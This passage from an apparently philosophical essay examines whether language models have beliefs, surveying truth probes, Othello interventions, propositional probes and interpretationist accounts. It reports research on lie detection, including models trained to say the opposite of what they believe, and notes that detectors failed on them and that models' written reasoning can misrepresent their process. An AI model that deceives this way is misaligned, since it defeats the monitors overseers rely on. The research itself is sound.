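The probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. A probe trained on all four kinds of sentence would rely on the general direction and classify every one correctly.

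The polarity-sensitive value is the same for "The tower is in Paris" and "The tower is not in Paris". It plausibly tracks whether the claim without the "not" is true, or even just whether "tower" and "Paris" go together. Either way, it doesn't show whether the model treats the whole sentence as true, so a researcher who reads a belief from it may attribute to the model the opposite of what it believes. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) also argues that a mind with an extra truth direction that it seldom used would be very different from ours. One might reply that a person who hears that the tower isn't in Rome also has to consider whether it is in Rome before deciding whether the sentence is true.

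### Recent tests of truth directions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative sentences from six topics and tested them on the negations of the same sentences. The probes failed on all six topics in the two smallest of the eight models, both versions of Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on five topics in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in a version of that model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Bao and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes, since the same simple probes work when the model represents truth consistently.

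Bao and colleagues counted any result above chance as a success. They measured the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence higher than a randomly chosen false one, so a value of 0.51 would be enough. The failures are also hard to interpret. In the Eiffel Tower example above, a probe trained only on affirmative sentences fails even though the model has a good general direction. The smaller models may therefore have lacked a consistent representation of truth, or may have had one that a more prominent feature obscured. Bao and colleagues suggest that the direction for affirmative sentences and the general direction become more alike as models become more capable.

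They also checked whether the probes could have produced a truth direction by themselves. On sentences about animals, the probes separated true from false perfectly using the trained Llama 3.1 8B model's activations. When they gave the same model random weights, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58. So the probes were using information the model had learned, though that information may concern something correlated with truth rather than truth itself.

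Probes trained on simple sentences also did better than chance on conjunctions ("*p* and *q*") and disjunctions ("*p* or *q*"). This is weaker evidence of logical understanding than success with negation, because a probe could beat chance on both even if the network's state recorded only how many of the two parts were true and ignored the words "and" and "or".

| Parts that are true | "*p* and *q*" | "*p* or *q*" |
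|---|---|---|
| 2 | true | true |
| 1 | false | true |
| 0 | false | false |

Every true conjunction would have a higher count than every false one, and the same would hold for disjunctions. The state would score perfectly on both tests, because Bao and colleagues ranked the two kinds of sentence separately. A better test would use one cut-off for both, since a count of 1 should mean "false" for a conjunction but "true" for a disjunction.

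Changes in wording and subject hurt the probes' performance less. Probes trained on simple statements worked on questions with proposed answers, including exam questions in 57 subjects. They did better on the exam questions than probes trained on those questions. Putting wrong answers in three of the five worked examples before a question made almost no difference, so the probes were apparently responding to the last answer rather than to the general reliability of the text.

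The same probes also worked when the correct answer depended on a passage in the prompt. This is mixed evidence that they detect beliefs, because a claim can be true in a story and false in the world, and a believer normally keeps the two apart. The passages were mostly ordinary articles about the real world, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model's states distinguish what is true in a passage from what is true in the world.

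Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter a model's answers to trivia questions. Of every 1,000 answers, about 553 were right. The probe accepted about 803, of which 514 were right, so it kept most of the right answers but also accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones. If the probe is supposed to detect truth, it was mistaken each time it accepted one of these roughly 290 wrong answers. But if it is supposed to detect belief, it may have been right to accept some of them, because the model may have believed them. The labels record only whether each answer is true, so they can't be used to tell which wrong answers the model believed.

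In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, in order to separate belief from truth and from speech. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and Cooney used this reasoning to check what each model believed, then confirmed that the beliefs carried over to other tasks. Earlier tests had mostly used prompts that told a model to lie. On tests of that kind, across 31 models with up to a trillion weights, probes did better with more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every method that relied on activations or word probabilities became much less accurate. Another language model that read the written reasoning was still right 82% of the time, weighting lies and honest answers equally. That comparison is partly unfair, because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Cooney nevertheless concludes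 that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. The check on the reasoning is closer to Davidson's method than to probing, because Cooney identified each belief from many connected statements and from what the model did on other tasks.

### Changing the game board

Evidence that a model uses a state is stronger if changing the state has the effects we would expect from its supposed content. In the best-known example, Li and colleagues changed an Othello model's activations to match a different board, and the model predicted moves that were legal on that board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model can't have copied them from its training games.

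In Othello's opening position, White has discs on D4 and E5, and Black has discs on E4 and D5. Black must place a disc so that a line of white discs lies between it and another black disc, so the legal moves are D3, C4, F5 and E6. If the disc on D4 were black instead, D3 and C4 would become illegal, F6 would become legal, and F5 and E6 would stay legal. A model that changes its representation of D4 from white to black should therefore also change its predictions about D3, C4 and F6. Which predictions should change depends on how the model represents E4, D5 and E5.

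The experiment is good evidence for a small body of connected representations. It also shows how a single representation can depend on others for its usual effects, but an atomist can accept this and still deny that the other squares are part of its content. The representations all concern one game board, so they fall far short of the background that Davidson thought a chess program lacked, such as some idea of what winning is.

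The results also depend on which concepts researchers look for. Li and colleagues looked for black and white discs and needed probes that were small neural networks. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple linear probes worked well when the categories were "mine" and "yours". The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so a black disc belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next. Friedman and Duede use this case to warn that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. For truth probes, they suggest "reasonableness" and "being widely believed by experts" as alternatives to truth that would fit nearly the same labels.

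### Reading whole propositions

A truth probe requires someone to supply the sentence it tests. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt tried to extract propositions directly from a model's activations. If the text states that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, their method should return "Greg works as a nurse" and "Laura works as a physicist".

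Detecting the words in a text doesn't show who has which job, because a text in which Greg is the physicist and Laura the nurse contains the same names and jobs as one in which they are swapped. The researchers used one set of probes to detect names, countries, occupations and foods, and a separate measure to find which name the model had connected with which property. They developed the method on simple sentences, and it also worked when they rewrote the same information as short stories or translated it into Spanish. In some cases it recovered what the text had stated even though the model's answers were wrong, for instance when the text contained a hidden instruction to answer falsely.

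This method comes closer to reading propositional content than a single truth direction does, because the same representation of Greg can combine with different occupations, as Evans's generality constraint requires. But it shows how the model has understood a text, which might be fiction, and not whether the model takes the text to be true.

Friedman and Duede raise a related problem for probes in general. A person can accept something without believing it, treating it as a basis for action for the time being, as a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence. Like belief, acceptance can guide what someone says and be largely consistent, but it changes with the practical situation, whereas belief should respond to evidence. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary both the situation and the evidence and see how the probe's readings change, which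 they can't do with one reading of one sentence.

### What the experimenter supplies

Each of these methods attributes something specific to a model, but relies on information that the researchers already had.

| Method | Labels | Choice of cases | Knowledge assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probes trained on labelled sentences** | Whether each sentence is true | Plain facts that nobody disputes | That the model has learned most of these facts |
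| **Contrast-Consistent Search** | None in training, but correct answers decide which end counts as "true" | Questions paired with opposite answers | That knowledge is the most prominent difference within the pairs |
| **Truth directions** | Whether each sentence is true, and whether it contains a negation | Affirmative and negated sentences on several topics | That the model understands negation |
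| **Othello probes** | The contents of each square | Game positions, including impossible ones | The rules, and whether to look for colours or for "mine" and "yours" |
| **Propositional probes** | The names and properties in each training text | Texts built from a fixed list of names and properties | The forms that a proposition can take |

Azaria and Mitchell required their sentences to be about information in the model's training data. They were in effect applying the principle of charity, because they could treat the true/false labels as a guide to the model's beliefs only by assuming that the model is right about most of that information.

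The model that learned from text placing every French landmark in Italy shows why the assumption matters. Suppose researchers train a probe on elements, animals and companies, about which this model is right, and then give it "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy". If the probe works, it returns "true", which is a correct reading of a false belief. If they instead train it only on correctly labelled sentences about French landmarks, the probe will match the labels best by reversing the model's beliefs, so it will return "false" for a sentence the model believes. If a model were wrong about everything, this would happen whatever topics the researchers chose, and the probe would make all of the model's errors look like true beliefs.

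For labelled probes, the truth requirement holds on its evidential reading, because researchers need a model to have many true beliefs to find out which of its states amount to taking a sentence to be true. The example doesn't support the constitutive reading, because the model's states and their effects are the same whichever sentences the researchers use for training. Researchers also don't have to rely on labels alone. They could change the model's activations along the direction they have found and check whether its travel advice changes. If moving "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy" towards one end of the direction makes the model stop sending tourists to Italy, that end means "false", even if the labels suggested otherwise.

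## What makes an internal state a belief

Suppose a probe finds a direction in a model's activations that separates true sentences from false ones, and changing the activations along that direction changes the model's answers. The model has a state with some connection to truth, but that state may not be a belief. Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether such a state is a belief, and most of them depend on much more than the state itself.

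### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a "belief-like" representation in a language model must meet four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They want a representation that works in the model as belief works in a person, and that researchers can measure and interpret. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The better it meets them overall, the more helpful they think it is to treat it as belief-like.

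*Accuracy* requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where the model should have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since the people who choose a model's training text could fill it with falsehoods that would be reasonable to accept. They decided against this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on much of the internet, and because they think truth explains success better than reasonableness does. They connect accuracy with Davidson's view that an interpreter must start by assuming the subject is mostly a "believer of truths", and with Lewis's version of charity.

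*Coherence* requires the decoded beliefs to approximately obey logic or the probability axioms, and to stay the same across rewordings of a sentence. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should believe just as strongly that the dog is to the left of the cup. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that theories of belief usually assume coherence, that a measurement is unreliable if it changes with the wording, and that observers couldn't say what an incoherent model believes. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, a model's credences that the Milky Way has an even number of stars and that it has an odd number should add up to 1, even though nobody knows which is true.

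*Uniformity* requires the same method of decoding to work on every subject. Suppose a probe trained on sentences about cities classifies 95% of them correctly as true or false, but only 5% of sentences about numbers. The model separates true from false sentences about numbers, but in the opposite direction, so researchers who knew this could reverse the probe's output for numbers and be right 95% of the time. Herrmann and Levinstein would count the reversed probe as a different method of decoding, so the representation would not be uniform. They want uniformity because it would let researchers read beliefs on subjects where they have no answers to check the probe against.

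*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output, as people rely on beliefs to decide what to do. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model advises someone going out in the rain on whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher pushes the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper because it offers some protection, it was probably using that state. Such a specific mistake is better evidence than a general drop in performance, which almost any damage to a network could cause.

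Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers change a model's representation of the word "People" from plural to singular, "is" should become a more likely next word than "are". The effect of changing a belief is less predictable because it depends on what else the model represents and what it is doing. For example, a deceptive model benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it gives different answers.

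### How strong the standards are

Herrmann and Levinstein's standards apply to a model's general way of marking sentences as true or false, not to individual beliefs. So a model can meet the accuracy standard and still have a false belief about, for example, the Eiffel Tower. Researchers have to examine many sentences to apply most of the standards.

| Standard | Reading that the reasons support | What researchers have to examine |
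|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Practical: true beliefs should explain success | Many sentences that they know to be true or false |
| **Coherence** | Evidential, or constitutive if Davidson is right | Sentences that are logically related or mean the same |
| **Uniformity** | Practical | Sentences on many different subjects |
| **Use** | Constitutive: guiding action is part of what belief is | One state, and its effects in combination with others |

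Accuracy would be too strict a requirement for an internal state to count as a belief. The model trained on text that places every French landmark in Italy falsely believes that the Eiffel Tower is there, and this belief helps it predict that text better than a true one would. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially selected text. Their argument for accuracy is therefore strongest when a model's success depends on being right about the world.

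Herrmann and Levinstein compare the role of coherence in their account to its role in Davidson and Lewis, but they justify it by saying that without some coherence, "we cannot make sense of" a model as representing truth. That is a claim about our evidence for belief. To show that coherence is part of what makes a state a belief, they would also need Davidson's assumption that an observer could discover any belief that exists, and they don't defend that assumption.

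Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly treat uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. They expect that better methods will let researchers decode more complicated representations, so a representation that seems irregular now may later count as uniform. They also grant that a model that tracked truth differently on each subject would have beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like representation.

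Use is the only one of the four standards that researchers can test on a single state. But the model in the rain example could not recommend the newspaper without also representing that newspapers give some protection and apples give none. The use standard therefore gives reason to expect related states, though it doesn't require them to be mostly true or consistent.

### Conditions that a lone state can meet

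In 2023, Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property of a text, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. *Representation in large language models* (2025) and Herrmann and Levinstein both discuss them:

1. *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could, in principle, represent the property wrongly.

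A single internal state can carry information, be used by the network, and misrepresent something. For example, a small network that sorts articles for a library might have a unit that switches on when an article is about the Eiffel Tower. The unit carries information about the article's topic, which the network uses to file the article under that heading. If the unit also switches on for an article about Blackpool Tower, it misrepresents that article, because the library built the network to find articles about the Eiffel Tower. The library's purpose determines what counts as a mistake, so the network doesn't need any other representations.

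Philosophers disagree about whether the third condition, that a state can misrepresent, is necessary. Harding includes it because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* replies that neither explains anything by itself, so the possibility of error doesn't help identify representations. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for their purposes, because any state that marks sentences as true or false could mark one wrongly. Chalmers thinks the condition is a test of a theory of content rather than part of what gives a state its content. It matters most for theories based on information, such as Dretske's, which have trouble allowing for error.

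Harding's conditions are much easier to meet than Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. Harding's information condition roughly corresponds to their accuracy standard, and the two versions of use are similar, but Harding has no counterpart to coherence or uniformity, the standards that most clearly require other states. If both lists are roughly right, a lone state could represent something without being a belief. This fits one reading of Mrs T's case, in which she still had a state with the content that McKinley was assassinated but no longer believed it.

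### States cut off from inference

People have many internal states that carry information but aren't beliefs. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls such a state "subdoxastic" if it helps to produce beliefs without being one. He gives three examples:

- **Grammar.** Speakers can tell whether a new sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rules. If their minds store those rules, the states that store them are subdoxastic.
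- **Depth.** The psychologist Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The viewers' visual systems had measured the shift, but the viewers couldn't say why they saw depth.
- **Pupils.** E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of the same young woman, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. They found her more attractive in that one but generally couldn't identify any difference.

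According to Stich, beliefs differ from these states in two ways. People can normally report their beliefs and become conscious of them. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can combine with others to lead to almost any conclusion. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule is part of English grammar, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If a colleague convinces you that the rule is part of English grammar, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Your language system may already have stored the rule, but that would not have led you to this conclusion.

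Stich adds that if a subdoxastic state were a belief, we couldn't say which belief it was. The obvious candidate in Julesz's experiment is the belief that a dot on one retina is slightly displaced. But a person with that belief could have learned it from an instrument and drawn many conclusions from it, whereas the state in the visual system leads only to a few beliefs about what the person sees. Like Davidson, Stich identifies a belief partly by its connections to other beliefs.

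A state can have one of his two features without the other. A later discussion, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who can consciously judge that a rule of grammar is correct but still doesn't infer that Chomsky is mistaken. It seems natural to say that this person believes the rule and is reasoning badly. If so, a belief can be isolated from inference as long as the person has conscious access to it, and integration is typical of beliefs but not necessary.

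Even where integration is necessary, it need not require an actual background of beliefs. Stich says that a belief can lead to almost any conclusion *given* suitable further beliefs, so a lone state might qualify if it would combine with other beliefs when they were present. The case of Mrs T also raises the question of whether the connections must be actual or only potential, and most of the people Stich asked about her required actual ones. Integration also does not support the truth requirement, since false beliefs combine with others as freely as true ones.

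### Is the state that a probe finds subdoxastic?

A successful probe shows only that a state carries information, which subdoxastic states do too. Some of the states researchers have found look more like subdoxastic states than beliefs. The polarity-sensitive direction, for example, may record only an early step in working out whether a sentence is true, and the edit that made a model locate the Eiffel Tower in Rome was poorly integrated with what the model represented about Rome.

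Stich's Chomsky example suggests a better test. A researcher could tell a model to use the blue form if the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the green form otherwise, and then ask which form to use. The model is unlikely to find the answer by word association, because ordinary text doesn't connect Paris with blue forms. A capable model would presumably choose blue, which would suggest that the model as a whole can use the fact in a new inference. To find out whether it relies on the state the probe detected, the researcher would push that state towards "false" and see whether the model switched to green. She would then repeat the test with many other arbitrary rules. If changing the state changed the model's choice under nearly all of them, the state would have the promiscuity that Stich describes. If it affected only the model's answers to true-or-false questions, it would be much more like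 the state in Julesz's experiment.

Recent work on models' internal states makes it important to run this test on the particular state a probe detects. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations that a model can talk about. They started from access-consciousness, which *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) defines as availability for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. This definition combines Stich's two features but leaves out his emphasis on conscious experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

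The Jacobian lens finds, for each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. The method averages over 1,000 texts to separate a general tendency to use a word from the effect of one particular context. At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

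To test whether these directions affect what the model reports, the researchers asked it to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They divided the model's representation of each item into a part that the lens could capture and a remainder, which contained about 93% of the variation. Then they swapped one item for another, such as soccer for rugby, in each part separately.

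| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item became one of the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the representation that the lens captures | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

When the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions later in the computation, the remainder's effect fell to zero. Most of what the model represents about a sport therefore has almost no influence on which sport it names.

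Another of their experiments closely resembles Stich's example of grammar. The researchers gave the model a passage in which the next word should be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the lens didn't detect the word "adjective" anywhere in the passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, the lens detected it at three places in the same passage. The model used the information in both cases but made it available for report only when the question required it. Stich similarly thought that if Hess asked his subjects about pupil size, the question might lead them to form a new belief instead of revealing one they already had.

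Gurnee and colleagues also report that a model with these directions suppressed could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This suggests that some of a model's representations are widely available but many are not. A probe can be accurate with either kind because it can use any information in the activations.

The findings bear only indirectly on beliefs about the Eiffel Tower, because the lens detects single words such as "soccer" and "adjective", not propositions that could be true or false. Even if the lens detected "Paris" while a model processed text about the tower, this wouldn't show that the model takes the tower to be in Paris. Researchers could combine the two methods by splitting a truth direction into the part the lens captures and the remainder, then changing each part separately in the test with the blue and green forms.

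### Thought logs and generalized attitudes

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. He argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know whether the system believes the proposition or has it as a goal.

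The long-term aim he proposes is "thought logging", which means building a second system to record the first one's attitudes over time. His example is a simple log of a chess program:

- Goal: I win this game of chess.
- Judgement (credence 0.8): if I move the queen to f8, I will win.
- Goal: I move the queen to f8.
- Action: I move the queen to f8.

If a system has infinitely many attitudes, no log could list them all, so Chalmers suggests recording only the active ones or the most important ones. A better log would also record the system's reasons, by linking earlier attitudes to the later ones they support.

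Existing methods can do only part of this. A probe tests propositions that researchers choose in advance, so it can't detect a thought they didn't anticipate. Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. They are networks trained to redescribe activations using a few active units out of a very large number. But these units mostly detect concepts rather than whole propositions. In a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that used up to 34 million units, for example, one responded especially to the Golden Gate Bridge. Models that reason in writing produce propositions directly, but what they write often misrepresents how they reached an answer.

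According to Chalmers, thought logging may still be possible because most theories of content rely on information, use or both. Researchers can find out what a state correlates with, then change the state and observe the effects. In principle, they could do this for one state at a time, although a judgement about the queen in a chess game explains a move only together with the goal of winning.

Davidson objects that a chess program doesn't really want to win. Chalmers can avoid this objection by attributing only generalized attitudes, which even a thermostat has without the rich background that Davidson required. But this lower standard doesn't settle what an attitude is about. Suppose a thermostat next to a radiator reads 70 degrees in a room at 60. It may be misrepresenting the temperature of the room or correctly representing the temperature of the air around it, and it behaves the same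 way on either description. Its owner can say that it is supposed to track the temperature of the room, but a language model's training may not settle whether a state tracks a tower or the words for it.

Chalmers also requires a small part of the background. He considers it plausibly constitutive of belief and desire that a system will do what it believes will bring about what it desires. A state that never combined with any goal could hardly satisfy this principle.

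Whether generalized attitudes change the subject depends on how people use the reports. Stich faced a similar issue with the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who argued that perception involves inference from the retina onwards, so the states involved are beliefs. Stich agreed that there may be inference at every stage, but not that only beliefs can take part in it. If psychologists called all of these states beliefs, he wrote, they would need a new word for the states that people now call beliefs, because the difference between the two would remain. Similarly, a researcher can define "generalized belief" so that a state counts as a generalized belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if it carries that information and affects some of the model's answers. But the definition gives readers no reason to expect everything else that "belief" ordinarily implies.

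Chalmers separates the study of generalized attitudes from the question of whether AI systems have genuine beliefs, and he thinks disputes about which states are "really" beliefs are partly verbal. The lower standard is useful as long as researchers report which effects they have tested.

### Belief and acceptance

Even a state that meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards might be an acceptance rather than a belief. Friedman and Duede take this distinction, between believing something and only acting on it, from the philosopher Michael Bratman. For example, a traveller may believe that her train will be on time but plan for it to be late, because a late train would make her miss a flight. Her acceptance that it will be late guides what she does and has to fit reasonably well with the rest of her plan. People can accept things on any subject, and what they accept is often true.

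Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. Sentences labelled true or false don't show whether a state responds to evidence, as a belief should, or to what is at stake, as an acceptance can.

Slocum and colleagues prompted models with false claims, and a probe often classified those claims as true. But the models may have accepted them only for the conversation, without believing them.

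The best reply is that researchers can use probes in many situations and also change the states they find. To test a model's state about the train, they could keep some things fixed and vary others:

| What the researchers change | If the state is a belief that the train will be on time | If the state is an acceptance that it will be late |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller now risks missing a coffee, not a flight | The reading stays the same | The reading may change, because planning for a delay no longer matters |
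| The railway has published new figures on delays | The reading changes if the figures are bad enough | The reading may stay the same, because the plan already allows for a delay |
| The user asks how likely a delay is, instead of asking for a plan | The reading stays the same | The reading should change |

Researchers could then change the state from "on time" to "late". If it is a belief, the model should change both its estimate of the delay and its travel plans. If it is an acceptance, only the plans should change. Friedman and Duede list several other things researchers can vary, including a model's standing instructions, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it receives.

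This test would work less well if models have fragmented beliefs, because those also vary with the situation. Researchers would have to check what causes the reading to change. If it changes when a mistake would have more serious consequences, with the wording and evidence held fixed, acceptance is the better explanation. Fragmentation is more likely if casual and formal wording produce different answers, however serious the consequences of a mistake.

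The reply answers the claim that research on internal states can't distinguish belief from acceptance, but it concedes much of Friedman and Duede's broader argument that such research needs evidence from behaviour. Friedman and Duede compare this research with work on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with an electric field. Biologists had studied the fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. They didn't realise that prey produce much more localised signals until they watched the fish catch prey. That discovery led them to a filtering mechanism in the nervous system that they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, researchers are unlikely to find the difference between belief and acceptance in a model's activations unless they already know in which situations the two should differ.

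Interpreting the results also requires assumptions about the model's other states. Changing what is at stake is informative only if the model represents how bad missing a flight would be and has something like the aim of preventing it, and new figures on delays help only if it understands what they measure. Researchers therefore need to attribute a background of beliefs and goals to the model before they can tell whether it believes or merely accepts that the train will be on time. This supports the richness requirement on its evidential reading, but a state could be a belief even if nobody knew enough about the model's other states to distinguish it from an acceptance.

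## How consistent language models are in what they say and decide

Much of what researchers know about a model's background of beliefs and goals comes from its behaviour. Interpretationists think behaviour alone can settle whether a model has beliefs, so on their view researchers can measure whether it is consistent enough to have them.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way of predicting behaviour that he called the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as rational and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purposes. The observer then predicts that the system will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone playing against a chess computer can't calculate what its circuits will do next, but can expect it to save its queen. Dennett held that a system has beliefs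 if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably in many different situations. Davidson would let the chess player reason this way but still deny that the computer wants to win. Dennett thought there was no further fact about what a system wants beyond the strategy's success in predicting its behaviour.

On this view, inconsistency gradually weakens a belief attribution. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett used pictures of black and white bars in which some of the dots have the wrong colour. If 90 of a picture's 900 dots are wrong, it is still quicker to say "bars" and list the exceptions than to describe every dot. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the bars have disappeared. Similarly, if researchers ask a model 100 questions whose answers depend on where the Eiffel Tower is, and 90 answers fit Paris, "it believes the tower is in Paris" is a useful summary. If the answers are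 spread evenly over a dozen cities, no such summary is available.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They hold that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Lederman judge an interpretation by its accuracy, power and tractability, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* A good interpretation uses a manageable number of beliefs to make many specific predictions, most of them correct. An interpreter could be perfectly accurate by attributing a separate belief for each wording of each question, but she couldn't use that list to predict the answer to a new question. She could also avoid errors by predicting only that the model will reply in English, but that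 prediction isn't specific enough.

Interpretationists have a reason to expect rough consistency, because an observer can't predict much from contradictory beliefs. Their view also links two readings of the consistency requirement, one on which a system needs consistency to have beliefs and one on which it needs consistency for belief attributions to be useful. If having beliefs consists in being predictable through belief attributions, then a system for which those attributions are useless has no beliefs.

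Schwitzgebel's account also relies on dispositions, but his stereotype for a belief includes feelings such as surprise. Researchers have no agreed way to test a model for those feelings, though they can test it for the rest of the stereotype. A model that shows 46 of 50 dispositions associated with believing that the tower is in Paris fits the stereotype better than one that shows 30, but Schwitzgebel doesn't say how many are enough for belief.

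A low score doesn't always mean that a model has irrational beliefs. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares the odd behaviour of language models with behaviour that puzzles social scientists when they study other cultures. It recommends the social scientists' pragmatic approach, which allows several kinds of explanation, including some that don't treat the behaviour as reasoned. For example, if a model changed its answer whenever a question ended with two spaces, an engineer would do better to study how the software divides text into tokens than to attribute to the model a belief about spaces.

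### From answering to believing

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour, but without first adopting a theory of what belief is. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They first argue that everyday descriptions of ChatGPT, such as that it answered a question or suggested a recipe, are literally true. They then argue that someone who answers a question normally knows the answer, someone who knows something believes it, and someone who acts has intentions. So if ChatGPT told a user where the Eiffel Tower is, it probably believes that the tower is in Paris.

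In *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that new text from a language model can get its meaning from the human text the model learned from, much as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. But a model can also make up a name and use it to refer to something new, which is harder to explain this way. If the model had beliefs, desires and intentions, that would explain it, and interpretationists can accept this explanation without looking inside the model.

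Cappelen and Dever's holism connects different kinds of mental state. They link answering with knowing, knowing with believing, and acting with intending. Davidson instead links the belief that the tower is in Paris with other beliefs, such as those about cities and buildings, and some of these links are logical. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for a wide range of capacities, which a model can have without having consistent beliefs. If it tells one user that the tower is in Paris and another that it is in Lyon, it has answered two questions, and each answer is evidence of a belief, though at most one can express knowledge. Cappelen and Dever treat such failures as the sort of mistakes people also make, which don't show that a system has no mind.

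Cappelen and Dever's argument depends on the everyday descriptions being literally true. Travellers would say that Davidson's airline computer *told* them when Flight 19 leaves. If that is literally true and the links have no exceptions, the computer believes that the flight leaves at 8:30. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the links provide only evidence of belief, and that the computer lacks the other capacities that would support the conclusion.

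But a model may need some consistency even to be described as doing things like answering questions. If a tour guide named a different city every time someone asked where the tower was, people would soon stop saying that he had told them where it was. Likewise, a model that constantly contradicted itself might count only as producing text that looks like answers. Cappelen and Dever's argument may therefore require some consistency, although consistency isn't part of the links between capacities.

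### One degree of belief and sixteen prompts

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used an experiment based on the interpretationist idea to ask whether an observer who assigns a model a single degree of belief about a question can use that degree of belief to predict how the model will respond to many different prompts. The experiment bears on whether language models have stable dispositions to act, which Goldstein and Levinstein left open.

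The researchers used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model received facts about a patient, such as age, weight and history of high blood pressure, and had to consider whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it received part of a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and had to consider whether a particular player was one. In the third, it received a description of a social science experiment and had to consider which of two groups would have the higher average result.

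For each case, they gave the model 16 prompts:

- One asked for a probability as a number.
- Two asked it to choose among five levels of likelihood, described in words in one prompt and as ranges of probability in the other.
- One asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
- Twelve asked for a decision on stated terms. Four gave a threshold of probability, four offered a bet, and four stated how much worse one kind of error was than the other.

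The twelve decisions formed sets of three with equivalent terms. Suppose a bet gains *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. For someone whose degree of belief is *p*, the expected gain is

*pr* − (1 − *p*),

which is positive if *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). When *r* is 4, one should accept the bet if *p* is above 20%. One matching prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. The other tells it that missing a sick patient is four times as costly as screening a healthy one. Anyone who simply maximises the expected result will give matching answers to all three.

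Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model has one degree of belief, *z*, about each case, and that this is all its 16 responses have in common. They linked *z* to each yes-or-no decision by the formula

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*),

where logit(*z*) is the natural logarithm of *z* / (1 − *z*). They estimated α and β for each prompt from the model's responses. They also required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief that the patient is ill always makes the model more likely to recommend screening. Without some restriction of this kind, a single number could encode any behaviour at all, and successful prediction would say little about belief.

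Suppose α is 2.77 and β is 2 for the prompt with the 20% threshold. If *z* is 0.4, logit(*z*) is about −0.41. The right-hand side of the formula is then about 1.96, so the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.96)), or about 0.88. The table compares this model with two others that also become more likely to say "yes" than "no" when *z* exceeds 0.2.

| Degree of belief, *z* | P(yes) if β = 0.5 | P(yes) if β = 2 | P(yes) if β = 5 |
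|---|---|---|---|
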